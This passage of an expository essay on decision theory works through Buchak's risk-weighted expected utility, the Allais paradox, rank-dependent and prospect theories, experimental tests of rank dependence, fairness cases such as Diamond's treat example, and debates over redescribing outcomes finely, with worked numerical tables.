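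Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows a convenient way to do the calculation. The method works down from the best outcome, weighting each outcome's utility by how much r rises when that outcome's probability is added to the probability of doing better. Here, the best outcome has a weight of (1/3)² = 1/9, the middle one (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 3/9, and the worst 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9.

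| z | Risky gamble, (10, 0, z) | Safe gamble, (3, 3, z) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/9 | 12/9 | Safe |
| 3 | 19/9 | 27/9 | Safe |
| 7 | 31/9 | 31/9 | Indifferent |
| 10 | 40/9 | 34/9 | Risky |
| 20 | 50/9 | 44/9 | Risky |

Her choice depends on what happens on blue, even though the two gambles are identical there. A sum over worlds can't produce this dependence, because z would cancel. An expected-utility agent would take the risky gamble whatever z is, because 10 + 0 is more than 3 + 3. This is why the commenter who corrected Ngo made an exception for Buchak's theory, since Ngo's remark about risk aversion is true of her.

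Every line in the table is still a weighted sum of three utilities, but it is not a sum over worlds because each weight depends on the rank of the outcome. Blue has a weight of 5/9 when it brings the worst outcome and 1/9 when it brings the best.

This explains the pattern in the table. As z rises from 0 to 3, the safe gamble's lead grows from 2/9 to 8/9, because blue is the worst world under the safe gamble but the middle one under the risky gamble. At z = 3, the safe gamble is a complete guarantee, which is what makes L4 attractive to Maurice. As z rises from 3 to 10, the lead shrinks and then disappears, because blue becomes the best world under the safe gamble, where its weight is 1/9, but stays in the middle under the risky one, where its weight is 3/9.

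### What remains of the sum

For any z of at least 10, the risky gamble leads by 6/9. Blue is then the best world under both gambles and red is at least as good as white under both, so each colour keeps the same weight.

*The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle* (Chew and Wakker, 1996) turns this into a general rule. Two gambles are comonotonic if they never rank a pair of worlds in opposite ways. The rule applies the sure-thing principle only when all the gambles involved are comonotonic. It doesn't cover the switch from z = 0 to z = 10, because red is better than blue under (10, 0, 0) but worse under (3, 3, 10).

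Among gambles that rank the worlds alike, the agent's goal is an ordinary sum. Whenever blue is best and white worst, for example, it is

3/9 × utility on red + 5/9 × utility on white + 1/9 × utility on blue.

Three worlds can be ordered in six ways, so her whole goal consists of six such sums. Neighbouring sums agree where they meet, at gambles in which two worlds are equally good. If r(p) = p, all six sums weight the three colours equally, so the goal is again a single sum over worlds.

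Chew and Wakker assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that better outcomes make a gamble better, and that at least three separate events matter. They prove that the agent then satisfies the restricted principle exactly when her preferences have this patchwork form, which they call cumulative utility. REU is a special case. The proof relies on an extension of Debreu's theorem within each order, and the hard part is to show that the separate sums fit together.

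A single coin flip has too few worlds to test the sure-thing principle, but it can still show that a goal like Bob's is not a sum. In an example from Buchak, an agent's utility is linear in money and r(½) = ⅓, so the worse side of the coin gets two-thirds of the weight. Whenever heads is the worse side, $10 more on heads makes up for $20 less on tails, so she is indifferent between the two options in each of the first three pairs in the table.

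| First gamble (heads, tails) | Second gamble (heads, tails) | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $150 | $0, $170 | Indifferent |
| $110, $150 | $100, $170 | Indifferent |
| $10, $50 | $0, $70 | Indifferent |
| $110, $50 | $100, $70 | Second |

Suppose her preferences could be represented by adding a score for heads to a score for tails. The first two rows would then show that going from $0 to $10 on heads adds as much as going from $100 to $110. Given the third row, each of these steps would also add as much as going from $50 to $70 on tails, so she would have to be indifferent in the last row too. But tails is the worse side in the last row, and she values the gambles there at $70 and $80.

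### An objection from dominance

Ahmed objects that Maurice's preferences violate a version of the case-by-case reasoning that Savage's businessman used. Suppose the agent has utilities 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p², and only tickets 1–11 are in the draw. L3 then gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, and L4 gives her $1 million, which is worth 1, so she prefers L3. If only tickets 12–100 are in the draw, L3 and L4 pay the same. Case-by-case reasoning therefore favors L3, yet she prefers L4 when all 100 tickets are in the draw.

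Buchak accepts this reasoning only when each case is a single world. L4 is better on ticket 1 and L3 is better on tickets 2–11, so neither gamble is at least as good as the other in every world, and the rule does not rank them.

Ahmed replies with an example involving two lottery tickets, X and Y. Suppose you prefer X to Y, and someone offers you a choice between two bets on a coin toss. Both give you the same fixed prize on tails, but on heads one gives you X and the other gives you Y. It seems obvious that you should prefer the bet with X, but REU does not require this, because the fixed prize can affect how much X and Y each add to the value of the bet.

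The example is persuasive if one thinks of X and Y as finished goods, like a bicycle and a radio. It is less persuasive if one prefers X because it guarantees something. If the fixed prize is nothing, a bet that gives you X on heads guarantees nothing, so that reason no longer applies. Maurice would say the same about L2, which is an 11% chance of what L4 guarantees. So the objection probably won't persuade anyone who already thinks a guarantee matters for its own sake, though it does show that such a person must give up a very natural way of reasoning. A different objection is that someone with these preferences who chooses in stages can end up with a worse plan than one she could have had.

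### Relatives of Buchak's theory

Easwaran notes that Buchak's formula is identical to the one in John Quiggin's earlier theory of anticipated utility (1982). Quiggin's theory describes how people choose and takes the probabilities as given, whereas Buchak's is about which preferences are rational and derives the agent's probabilities, utilities and risk function from her preferences.

Quiggin's formula solved a problem in prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe real choices. Their theory weights each outcome according to its own probability, and gives small probabilities weights larger than the probabilities themselves. As Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) explain in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, this can make a worse gamble seem more valuable. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19 and a 5% chance a weight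 of 0.13, and values money linearly. A 10% chance of $100 is then worth $19 to her. But a 5% chance of $100 together with a 5% chance of $99 is worth $13 + $12.87 = $25.87, although it never pays more and may pay a dollar less.

If weights depend on rank, splitting an outcome into two nearly equal ones hardly changes their combined weight, so the problem disappears. Tversky and Kahneman therefore used rank-dependent weights in cumulative prospect theory (1992), which also measures gains and losses from a starting point. Their weighting function is usually steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, so it satisfies the condition for Maurice's choices without being convex.

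Some theories give up the sum over worlds without using ranks. In the group that Chew and Wakker describe, if an agent prefers one lottery to another, she ranks any random mixture of the two between them. An early example is weighted utility, in which each outcome has a weight as well as a utility, and the agent values a lottery by dividing the expected value of weight times utility by the expected weight. Because she divides by a total that includes every world, each world affects how much the others count. Suppose winning nothing has a weight of 3 and a utility of 0, while $1 million and $5 million each have a weight of 1 and utilities of 1 and 1.2. L1 is then worth 0.043 and L2 0.040, while L3 is worth 0.990 and L4 exactly 1, so this agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as Maurice does.

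Investors sometimes score a gamble by its average payoff minus some multiple of its variance, the average squared distance from that average. This isn't a sum over worlds either, because the penalty for each outcome depends on the average across all of them. It can also lead to bad choices. If the penalty is a tenth of the variance, a free coin flip for $40 or nothing scores 20 − 40 = −20, so the investor would turn it down.

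Dislike of unknown probabilities is a separate attitude, although it too can lead to violations of the sure-thing principle. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins in both cases, they would rather bet on black or yellow, which covers exactly 60 balls, than on red or yellow. An REU agent can't have both preferences, because the first would mean she thinks red is more likely than black, and then she would also have to think red or yellow is more likely than black or yellow.

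Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, point out that most theories built for Ellsberg's example reduce to expected utility when the probabilities are known, so they cannot account for Maurice's preferences. Theories such as Quiggin's can, but they don't account for Ellsberg's example. Van Oosten and Wang use a model that combines the two kinds of theory, for which Buchak also proposed axioms in 2025. In this model, the agent first judges how likely each event is, in a way that may allow for her ignorance, and then applies something like a risk function to the result.

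### How often people choose like Maurice

The evidence for Buchak's claim that most people share Maurice's preferences is mixed. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. An earlier version, covering 83 experiments and 9,152 pairs of choices, gives the results of each experiment. Choosing L1 and L3, or L2 and L4, fits expected utility. L1 with L4 is the Allais pattern, and L2 with L3 is the reverse. The table shows two experiments by Conlisk, three by Huck and Müller, and one by Blavatskyy alone.

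| Experiment | People | Fits expected utility | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk (1989), imaginary millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk (1989), the same in three steps | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller (2012), Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller (2012), Dutch public, real prizes up to $28 | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
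| Huck and Müller (2012), students, real prizes up to $28 | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Blavatskyy (2013), real prizes up to $34 | 70 | 51.4% | 4.3% | 44.3% |

A majority of participants showed the Allais pattern in only a few of the 83 experiments, and nearly all of those used large imaginary prizes. Across all the experiments with imaginary prizes, the Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse, but with real prizes the reverse was slightly more common.

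The size of the prizes may matter more than whether they are real. When Huck and Müller offered the Dutch public imaginary prizes of up to $28, 15.4% showed the Allais pattern, slightly fewer than with real prizes of the same size. So the best evidence for the paradox comes from choices that participants knew were hypothetical. The paradox could still be important, because people may want a guarantee precisely when the sums would change their lives.

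Presentation also matters. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that the Allais pattern is 13.5 percentage points more likely when people see the gambles as plain lists of prizes and probabilities than when the gambles are shown in steps or as frequencies. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from confusion. If most people preferred the safer gamble both times but made more mistakes when comparing 10% with 11%, some would show the Allais pattern by accident.

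The reverse pattern is harder to explain. Compared with L4, L3 moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the $1 million prize, ten to $5 million and one to nothing. In Blavatskyy's experiment, the risky gamble moved 25 points to a better outcome and 25 to a worse one, and the reverse pattern was ten times as common as the Allais pattern. Three other teams also found a reversal with even splits.

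No convex risk function can produce this. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of the middle prize 1, and that of the top prize v.

1. Someone who shows the reverse pattern prefers a 50% chance of the middle prize to a 25% chance of the top one, so r(0.5) > r(0.25) × v.
2. She also prefers the risky gamble to the middle prize for certain, so r(0.75) + r(0.25) × (v − 1) > 1.
3. Together, these imply r(0.5) − r(0.25) > 1 − r(0.75).

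So raising a probability from 25% to 50% must count for more than raising it from 75% to 100%, but a convex weighting function is steepest near 100%. The usual weighting function in cumulative prospect theory is also too steep there to fit these choices. If the choices reflect people's real preferences, they are evidence against expected utility. They are also evidence that the theories economists designed to replace it, in their standard forms, don't accurately describe how people choose.

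### Gambles with three equal chances

Maurice's choices don't show that an outcome's weight depends on its rank. He might add up one term for each outcome, with a weight that depends only on the outcome's probability, as in the original prospect theory. Birnbaum and Beeghley ruled out this explanation in *Violations of Branch Independence in Judgments of the Value of Gambles* (1997) by making every outcome equally likely. Weights that depend only on probability are then all equal, so an outcome that two gambles share can't affect which is better.

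Forty-six psychology students priced 168 gambles, each with an equal chance of paying one of three amounts of money. For each gamble, they stated the highest price a buyer should pay and the lowest price a seller should accept.

One comparison was between ($12, $96, z) and ($39, $45, z), which has the same structure as the choice between the risky and safe gambles on three balls. As buyers, the students on average put a higher price on the narrow pair, $39 and $45, when z was $49 or less, and on the wide pair when z was $124 or more. This violates separability in the same direction as the agent with r(p) = p² does. If utility is linear in money, the weights that best fit the buyers' prices are 56% for the lowest amount, 36% for the middle one and 8% for the highest, which is close to that agent's 56%, 33% and 11%.

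The standard version of cumulative prospect theory predicts the opposite. It gives the middle amount the least weight, about 18%, so it ranks the wide pair higher when z is low and the narrow pair higher when z is high. The results therefore count against expected utility, the original prospect theory, and cumulative prospect theory with its usual weights, but a rank-dependent theory with different weights can fit them.

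However, the weights changed with the student's role. As sellers, the same people gave 27% of the weight to the lowest amount, 52% to the middle and 21% to the highest, and 35 of the 46 reversed their ranking of a wide and a narrow pair as z changed. If the risk function represents a person's settled policy towards risk, it's odd that it depends on whether she is buying or selling. The students also named prices instead of choosing between gambles, which may have led them to think about the gambles differently.

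### Direct tests of rank dependence

Bernheim and Sprenger tested whether an outcome's rank affects its weight, without assuming anything about the shape of the utility or weighting function. They took a gamble with outcomes X, Y and Z, where Z was the worst, and raised Y by a small amount. They then measured how far Z had to fall to leave the participant indifferent, and repeated this with different values of X.

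If value is a sum over worlds, the fall in Z that an agent will accept in exchange for a rise in Y can't depend on X, because X is the same before and after. For a rank-dependent agent, the acceptable fall changes when X drops below Y. Suppose the three outcomes are equally likely, r(p) = p², utility is linear in money, and Y rises by $5. If X is above Y, Y is the middle outcome with a weight of 3/9, and the agent will accept $3 less on Z, the worst outcome, which has a weight of 5/9. If X is between Y and Z, Y is the best outcome with a weight of 1/9, and she will accept only $1 less on Z.

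The participants' average answers moved by only −3% to +3% as Y's rank changed, and the data rule out changes of more than 7% with 95% confidence. The usual version of cumulative prospect theory predicts changes of −22% to −46% for the same gambles.

Bernheim and Sprenger tested two possible explanations for the missing rank effect, and their results supported neither. The first is that people treat probabilities almost linearly, which would leave no rank effect to find. When the researchers changed the probabilities while keeping the ranks fixed, they found that the weighting function was about 19% flatter between 40% and 70% than between 70% and 90%, so the participants did not treat probabilities linearly. The second is that people ignore X because it is the same in both gambles. The researchers raised X and lowered both Y and Z, so that nothing stayed the same, and still found no effect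 of rank. In *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) repeated the work with changes that addressed five criticisms of the procedure and got the same result.

This is strong evidence against rank dependence as a description of how people choose, whether in Quiggin's theory, cumulative prospect theory or Buchak's formula. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the prices Birnbaum and Beeghley collected. An experiment by Weber and Kirsner, also from 1997, may explain part of the conflict, because it found more support for rank dependence when people priced lotteries than when they chose between them.

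The finding also supports separability, within limits. When the gambles had three outcomes with fixed probabilities, the rate at which people would trade Y for Z did not depend on X, as one would expect if their goals were sums over those three worlds. But a sum does not fit the results of another of Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments. They split one outcome of a two-outcome gamble into two amounts, one slightly higher and one slightly lower, and people valued the gamble noticeably less. The original prospect theory predicts that they would value it more, and cumulative prospect theory predicts almost no change.

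Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people like gambles with fewer outcomes because they are easier to understand. A sure $1 million is the simplest gamble, so this could also help explain why L4 is popular.

None of this refutes Buchak, because her theory is about what it is rational to prefer, and Bob's reason for wanting a guarantee is no worse if few people share it. But she supports the theory partly by pointing out that ordinary people seem to care about the overall shape of a gamble and that their preferences look sensible. If many of them choose L4 because it is easy to understand, their choices are weaker evidence for her theory.

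## One treat for two children, and how finely outcomes are described

Maurice and Bob depart from a sum over worlds because they want a guarantee. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a case in which someone departs from it for a different reason. In Mark Machina's later version, a parent has one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind whether her daughter, Abigail, or her son, Benjamin, gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin for it than simply give it to either of them.

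| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail | Abigail |
| Give it to Benjamin | Benjamin | Benjamin |
| Toss, with heads for Abigail | Abigail | Benjamin |
| Toss, with heads for Benjamin | Benjamin | Abigail |

If both outcomes have the same utility, all four plans have the same expected utility, so the parent should be indifferent. Giving each world its own scoring function doesn't help.

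1. She prefers the toss with heads for Abigail to giving Abigail the treat. Abigail gets it on heads under both plans, so on tails Benjamin must score more than Abigail.
2. She prefers the toss with heads for Benjamin to giving Benjamin the treat. Benjamin gets it on heads under both plans, so on tails Abigail must score more than Benjamin.
3. These two results contradict each other.

Her preferences therefore violate the sure-thing principle, and the conflict is more basic than it was for Maurice. He prefers more money in any given world, whatever happens in the others. But which child she wants to get the treat on tails depends on who gets it on heads, so her preferences are not even weakly separable.

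Every plan gives one treat to one child, and she chooses a plan with an uncertain result over two with certain results, so risk aversion can't explain her choice. Buchak's risk-weighted theory can't explain it either. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015), that theory never values a gamble more highly than its best prize. Ngo also names fairness as a source of non-separability, and he is right about that.

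Diamond was arguing against utilitarianism as a way of making social choices, and his example is a problem for Harsanyi's planner, who would be indifferent between the four plans. Bradley and Stefánsson's version makes the stakes clearer. A hospital has one kidney for two patients with equal need and equal rights to treatment, so one of them will die. Most people would think this less bad if a fair lottery had decided who got the kidney, since the patient who died would at least have had a chance.

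The parent will favour the toss if the goal is to maximise the sum of the square roots of the children's chances of getting the treat. A toss scores √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41, while giving the treat to either child scores 1 + 0 = 1. This goal is a sum over children, but it is not a sum over worlds, and neither was the goal of the stallholder who counted only the fruit she was sure to have.

### Counting the draw as part of the outcome

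A defender of expected utility can reply that the table omits how the child was chosen. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". Suppose the treat has a utility of 1 after a fair draw and 0.8 otherwise, whichever child gets it. Each toss is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and giving the treat directly to either child is worth 0.8. The contradiction disappears because a toss and a direct gift no longer have the same outcome when the coin lands heads.

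The same move works for Maurice. He chose L1 over L2, but he chose L4, a sure $1 million, over L3, which has a 1% chance of paying nothing. If he gets nothing from L3, he will know that he could have had $1 million for certain. If he gets nothing from L1, he has little to regret, because on 89 of its 90 losing tickets L2 would have paid nothing too. So "nothing, when I could have had $1 million" may be a worse outcome for him than plain nothing.

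Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, as before, and let v be the utility of nothing with regret. L3 is then worth 0.89 + 0.2 + 0.01v, which is less than 1 only if v is below −9, so the regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as $1 million is good. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, sets out another redescription, in which $1 million is worth more when it is certain. With the same utilities, this works if certainty adds more than 0.09 to the utility of $1 million.

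Both versions fit Maurice's two choices, but they make different predictions about others, such as a choice between a sure $1 million and some chance of $5 million. If regret has a utility of −10, he will give up the $1 million only for a chance above 91.7%. If certainty instead adds 0.1 to utility, he will give it up for any chance above 55%. Redescribing outcomes can therefore be a testable claim about what someone cares about, provided that the descriptions and their utilities stay fixed across choices.

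### Broome's rule

Without some such constraint, one can explain away any counterexample to the sure-thing principle by redescribing the outcomes. Samuelson, who had come to accept the principle, wrote in 1952 that if he answered every counterexample by moving to a larger space of outcomes, people could regard his theories as "irrefutable and meaningless".

Faria reviews several proposals for limiting how finely outcomes can be described. Allais wanted to distinguish outcomes only by their money prizes, which makes Maurice's preferences a clear violation. Machina suggested allowing any physically observable difference, and Amartya Sen any difference outside the mind. Under either of these last two rules, a coin toss could count as a difference but a private feeling of regret could not.

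In 1991, the philosopher John Broome proposed a different kind of limit, which is that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It would be irrational for the parent to care whether the coin that gave Abigail the treat showed heads or tails, so these count as the same outcome. But the parent can rationally care whether the draw was fair, so Abigail getting the treat in a fair draw is a different outcome from her getting it in an unfair one.

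I think most people would agree that regret also passes this test, because it is unpleasant, and that is a reason to prefer an outcome without it even if the feeling is unreasonable.

The rule is harder to apply to Bob, who expects no regret and just prefers a guarantee. After the draw, $1 million that was certain buys the same things as $1 million from a lucky ticket. Faria objects that certainty is a property of the whole gamble, not of any single outcome, because it means getting the same result in every world.

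Broome answered that value arising from a comparison between worlds can still be found within each world. An agent feels anxiety or relief in the actual world, even if thoughts of other worlds caused the feeling. Fairness is not a feeling, but he argued that an outcome includes everything that happens in a world, including how the parent chose. He also thought an outcome could have properties that concern what might have been. A wooden ship that rots at the bottom of the sea was still inflammable, although it never burned. According to Faria, Broome later changed his mind about treating Diamond's kind of fairness in this way.

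Broome's rule keeps the sure-thing principle from being empty only for those who accept that some preferences between outcomes are irrational in themselves. Many decision theorists, following David Hume, instead hold that rationality concerns only how well people pursue their desires, not which desires they have. If they are right, no preference between two outcomes that differ at all is irrational, so Broome's rule allows every distinction between outcomes and the sure-thing principle places no constraint on preferences.

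### Gambles that could not exist

Redescription also creates a problem for the proof that a rational agent has probabilities and utilities. To apply the sure-thing principle, we must be able to change the outcomes that two gambles share without changing the others. Savage therefore assumed that the agent can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to worlds, including those that give the same outcome in every world.

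Some of these gambles make no sense once the description of an outcome includes facts about other worlds. For example, one gamble would give "Abigail gets the treat after a fair draw" on both heads and tails, but a draw that Abigail wins either way isn't fair. Another would pay "$1 million that was certain" on ticket 1 and nothing on the other 99, in which case the $1 million wasn't certain. Changing who gets the treat on tails can also change the outcome on heads, because it can make a fair draw unfair.

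Faria reports that Broome recognised this problem but did not think it serious. The formula for expected utility does not imply that all these gambles exist, so it could be correct even if Savage's assumption is false. Broome expected that someone could derive the formula without the assumption, but he gave no proof. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have argued that two gambles with a constant outcome are enough for problems with finitely many outcomes, though Faria notes that many of Savage's important results need the infinite case.

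The impossible gambles remove a reason for thinking that the parent's redescribed goal must be a sum, because Savage's conditions are much weaker if most of the gambles they mention could never exist. The goal may still be a sum.

### Pettigrew's two steps

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses redescription as part of an argument against Buchak. He first argues that a rational agent combines probabilities and utilities by taking an expectation. He then argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows, if we describe the outcomes finely enough.

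The first step draws on a result by the statistician Bruno de Finetti and has three main premises:

- The value an agent places on an option should be her estimate of the utility it will bring.
- Her estimates and degrees of belief are better the closer they are to the truth, where the square of each difference measures the error.
- She should not hold estimates and beliefs if some alternative would be closer to the truth in every world.

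Suppose a gamble is worth 1 on heads and 0 on tails. An agent with r(p) = p² gives heads a probability of ½ but values the gamble at ¼. An alternative is to set both the probability and the value to ⅜.

| Probability of heads | Value of the gamble | Total error on heads | Total error on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ¼ | 0.25 + 0.5625 = 0.8125 | 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125 |
| ⅜ | ⅜ | 0.3906 + 0.3906 ≈ 0.781 | 0.1406 + 0.1406 ≈ 0.281 |

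The alternative is closer to the truth whichever way the coin lands. If an agent's value for this gamble equals her probability of heads, as expected utility requires, no alternative is closer to the truth in both worlds.

The result depends on squaring the errors. If one adds up the plain differences instead, both rows have an error of 1.25 on heads and 0.75 on tails, so neither is better. A good argument against using plain differences is that they reward people for exaggerating. Someone who is 60% confident of heads would expect an error of 0.48 if she reported 60%, but only 0.4 if she claimed to be certain.

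The first premise is much easier to reject. Bob can agree that his best estimate of what a coin flip for $100 will pay is $50, and still sell the flip for $30. His figure of $25 is the sure amount he would accept in exchange for the flip, not a forecast of what it will pay, and de Finetti's result doesn't show that the two have to be equal. Anyone who already thinks that rational people choose by their estimates will find the argument compelling, but Buchak and her critics disagree about whether they do.

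The second step is mathematically correct, but it is too easy. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, L3 has a risk-weighted value of 0.9901 and an expected utility of 1.09. Subtracting 0.0999 from the utility of every L3 outcome makes the expected utility equal the risk-weighted value. So does multiplying each utility by the ratio of its decision weight to its probability. The second method gives $1 million from L3 a utility of 1.09 and $5 million from L3 a utility of 0.2, so winning the larger prize would be worse. We can't tell from Maurice's choices between gambles which method, if either, describes what he cares about.

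These labels also undo the simplicity that made additive goals attractive. With three worlds and ten possible prizes, there are 1,000 gambles. An expected-utility agent needs ten utilities and the probabilities. If every outcome is labelled with its gamble, she may need 3,000 utilities, which is more than the 1,000 numbers needed to list how good each gamble is. The short way to record the labelled utilities is to keep the ten ordinary ones and add the risk function, which is Buchak's theory again. The parent's redescription adds far less complexity, since it only doubles the number of outcomes from two to four.

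In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that people who follow her theory are rational and that expected utility can't capture their preferences. Faria cites her further objection that describing outcomes finely removes the connection between what someone chooses in one situation and what he should choose in a very similar one. This objection is fair when the descriptions name the gamble, but less so when they mention fairness or regret, which can recur in many different choices.

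### When the value of a result depends on what would have happened

Bradley and Stefánsson agree that fairness matters to the value of what happens, but they think one should explain what makes an outcome fair rather than just label it "fair". They start from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which agents value propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true.

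They add propositions about what would have happened. In their model, a complete possibility lists the actual world and, for each supposition, the world that would have been actual if the supposition had been true. For the parent, the list only needs to include who gets the treat and who would have got it if the coin had landed the other way.

| What happens | If the coin had landed the other way | Desirability |
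|---|---|---|
| Heads, Benjamin gets it | Abigail would have got it | 1 |
| Tails, Abigail gets it | Benjamin would have got it | 1 |
| Heads, Benjamin gets it | Benjamin would have got it | 0.8 |
| Tails, Benjamin gets it | Benjamin would have got it | 0.8 |

The first two rows show how the toss that gives Benjamin the treat on heads can turn out, so the toss has a desirability of 1. The last two show how giving Benjamin the treat outright can turn out, so that option has a desirability of 0.8. The numbers are the same as in the redescription, but the difference between them now comes from the structure of the plans. Maurice's regret has the same form, since getting nothing after a risky choice is worse for him if another choice would have guaranteed him something. Bradley and Stefánsson consider it an advantage that one account covers both cases.

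It also lets Bradley and Stefánsson rebut Samuelson's argument from mutually exclusive outcomes. Broome put that argument as a question: how could something that never happens affect the value of something that does? Bradley and Stefánsson call the underlying idea, that only the actual world matters, ethical actualism, and they show that it differs from separability. Suppose the coin has landed heads, and a parent still thinks it better that Benjamin would have got the treat on tails. If she thinks so regardless of who gets it on heads, her preferences are separable, even though she cares about something that didn't happen.

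Actualism does not guarantee separability either. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and you learn that you would find it if you opened the left one. Even if you care only about what actually happens, this matters to you, because it means the right box is empty.

In their framework, separability means that if Y₁, …, Yₙ are what would happen under n mutually exclusive suppositions, then

Des(Y₁, …, Yₙ) = Des(Y₁) + … + Des(Yₙ).

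Bradley and Stefánsson prove that desirability takes the form of an expected utility only if the agent satisfies both this condition and a strong version of actualism. Her beliefs must also treat what would happen under one supposition as independent of what would happen under another. The boxes violate that requirement, yet the person who opens them is not irrational. They conclude that rationality does not require expected utility.

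The box example does less damage to ordinary expected utility than to the general version in "Additive Goals over Possible Worlds". Savage would avoid the problem by treating the location of the prize as the world and opening a box as the act. The paper accepts that the theory can be limited to fully specified results, but replies that it would still require the same independence among those results. If the theory excluded every case in which people care about what might have been, it would no longer apply to Maurice or the parent.

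In this theory, the desirability of a gamble is still a weighted sum with one term for each world. But the term for heads depends on what would have happened on tails, so the worlds don't make separate contributions. A list of what happens on heads and on tails fully specifies a gamble, and each list can have its own desirability, so the theory allows more or less any ranking of fully specified gambles. It does place a constraint, much weaker than additivity, on how an agent values her situation when she is unsure which gamble she has. If the parent doesn't know whether her husband has tossed a coin or simply picked Benjamin, the desirability of her situation has to lie between those of the two plans.

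### When a sure million is itself a gamble

Defenders of expected utility want fuller descriptions of outcomes. Buchak's theory needs them too, but because lumping outcomes together can change a gamble's risk-weighted value. Take a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². Its risk-weighted value is 5/9. Suppose the two worse outcomes are treated as a single outcome with probability ⅔. That outcome is an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth ¼, and using this figure lowers the whole gamble's value to 4/9. Expected utility is 1 either way. Buchak holds that her theory applies only to final outcomes, whose value doesn't depend on anything further.

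Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that $1 million is not a final outcome, because someone who wins it may still fall ill, lose it in a lawsuit, or have an unexpectedly happy life. Thoma and Weisberg keep r(p) = p² but replace each amount of money in the Allais gambles with a bell curve of possible lives. The curves are centred on 0 for winning nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, each with a standard deviation of 0.2.

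| Gamble | Money as the final outcome | With the rest of life included |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| L2 | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| L3 | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| L4 | 1 | 0.887 |

The agent now prefers L3 to L4, so she no longer shows Maurice's pattern. Thoma and Weisberg call her risk-seeking, though this means only that she takes the riskier option. She still values L3 well below its average utility of 1.09.

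If a gamble has chance p of reaching some level, p² is the chance that two independent draws from it both reach that level, so this agent values a gamble at the average of the worse of two draws. With L4, both draws are lives with $1 million, and the worse one is on average 0.113 below the centre. With L3, the two draws have the same prize only about 80% of the time. When the prizes differ, the worse life is almost always the one with the smaller prize, and ordinary luck makes no difference on average. The uncertainty of life therefore lowers the value of L4 by 0.113 but that of L3 by only about 0.09, and this difference is enough to remove L4's original lead of 0.0099.

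Thoma and Weisberg tried other risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they found none that produces Maurice's choices, because as x rises, L2 overtakes L1 before L4 overtakes L3. With a standard deviation of 0.1, any x from 2.05 to almost 2.9 works, but with 0.19, only a narrow range between 2.5 and 2.6 does. They regard all of these values of x as extreme, since even someone with x = 2 would refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip to win $299. They also find a standard deviation of 0.1 implausible, because it makes the agent practically certain that her life with $1 million will be better than she expected it to be without the money.

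Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, gave two answers, the first of which was to change the model. She thought that $5 million should have a utility of about 1.3 rather than 2, and that the curves should be lopsided because money protects people against the worst possibilities. A life with $1 million will probably be very good, with a small and shrinking chance of being much worse. A life without it will probably be fine, with a small chance of being great. With these changes, r(p) = p² yields Maurice's choices when the spread is as high as 0.17.

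Her second answer was to take the thought experiment at face value. Someone who asks whether the $1 million might make him miserable has not accepted the set-up, just like someone who responds to a trolley problem by offering to jump onto the track. The money stands for something good in itself. She cited a small study by Adam Oliver in which 14 of 38 people showed the Allais pattern when the prizes were states of health. She added that if people really face the more complicated choice, their reasoning doesn't apply to it but is still good reasoning about the simple one.

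In a 2020 rejoinder, Thoma and Weisberg noted that 0.17 was a scale parameter, and that the standard deviation of Buchak's lopsided curves was only 0.106, close to the figure she had agreed was too small. In her model, the chance was still only about 1 in 3 million that someone with $1 million would end up no better off than she would have expected to be without it. They also saw no reason for the lopsided shape, because money makes the best possibilities more likely as well as making the worst ones less likely.

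They replied to the second answer that nobody ever faces the simple choice, since any prize is an addition to a life full of other risks. If Maurice chooses L4 over L3 in real life for the reason he gives in the thought experiment, Buchak's theory may imply that he is irrational, although she designed it to show that people like him are not. This seems right, and it limits the theory's use as practical advice, but it doesn't refute her claim about the simple case. A person who knew that nothing else was uncertain could still want a guarantee, and whether that is rational would remain in dispute.

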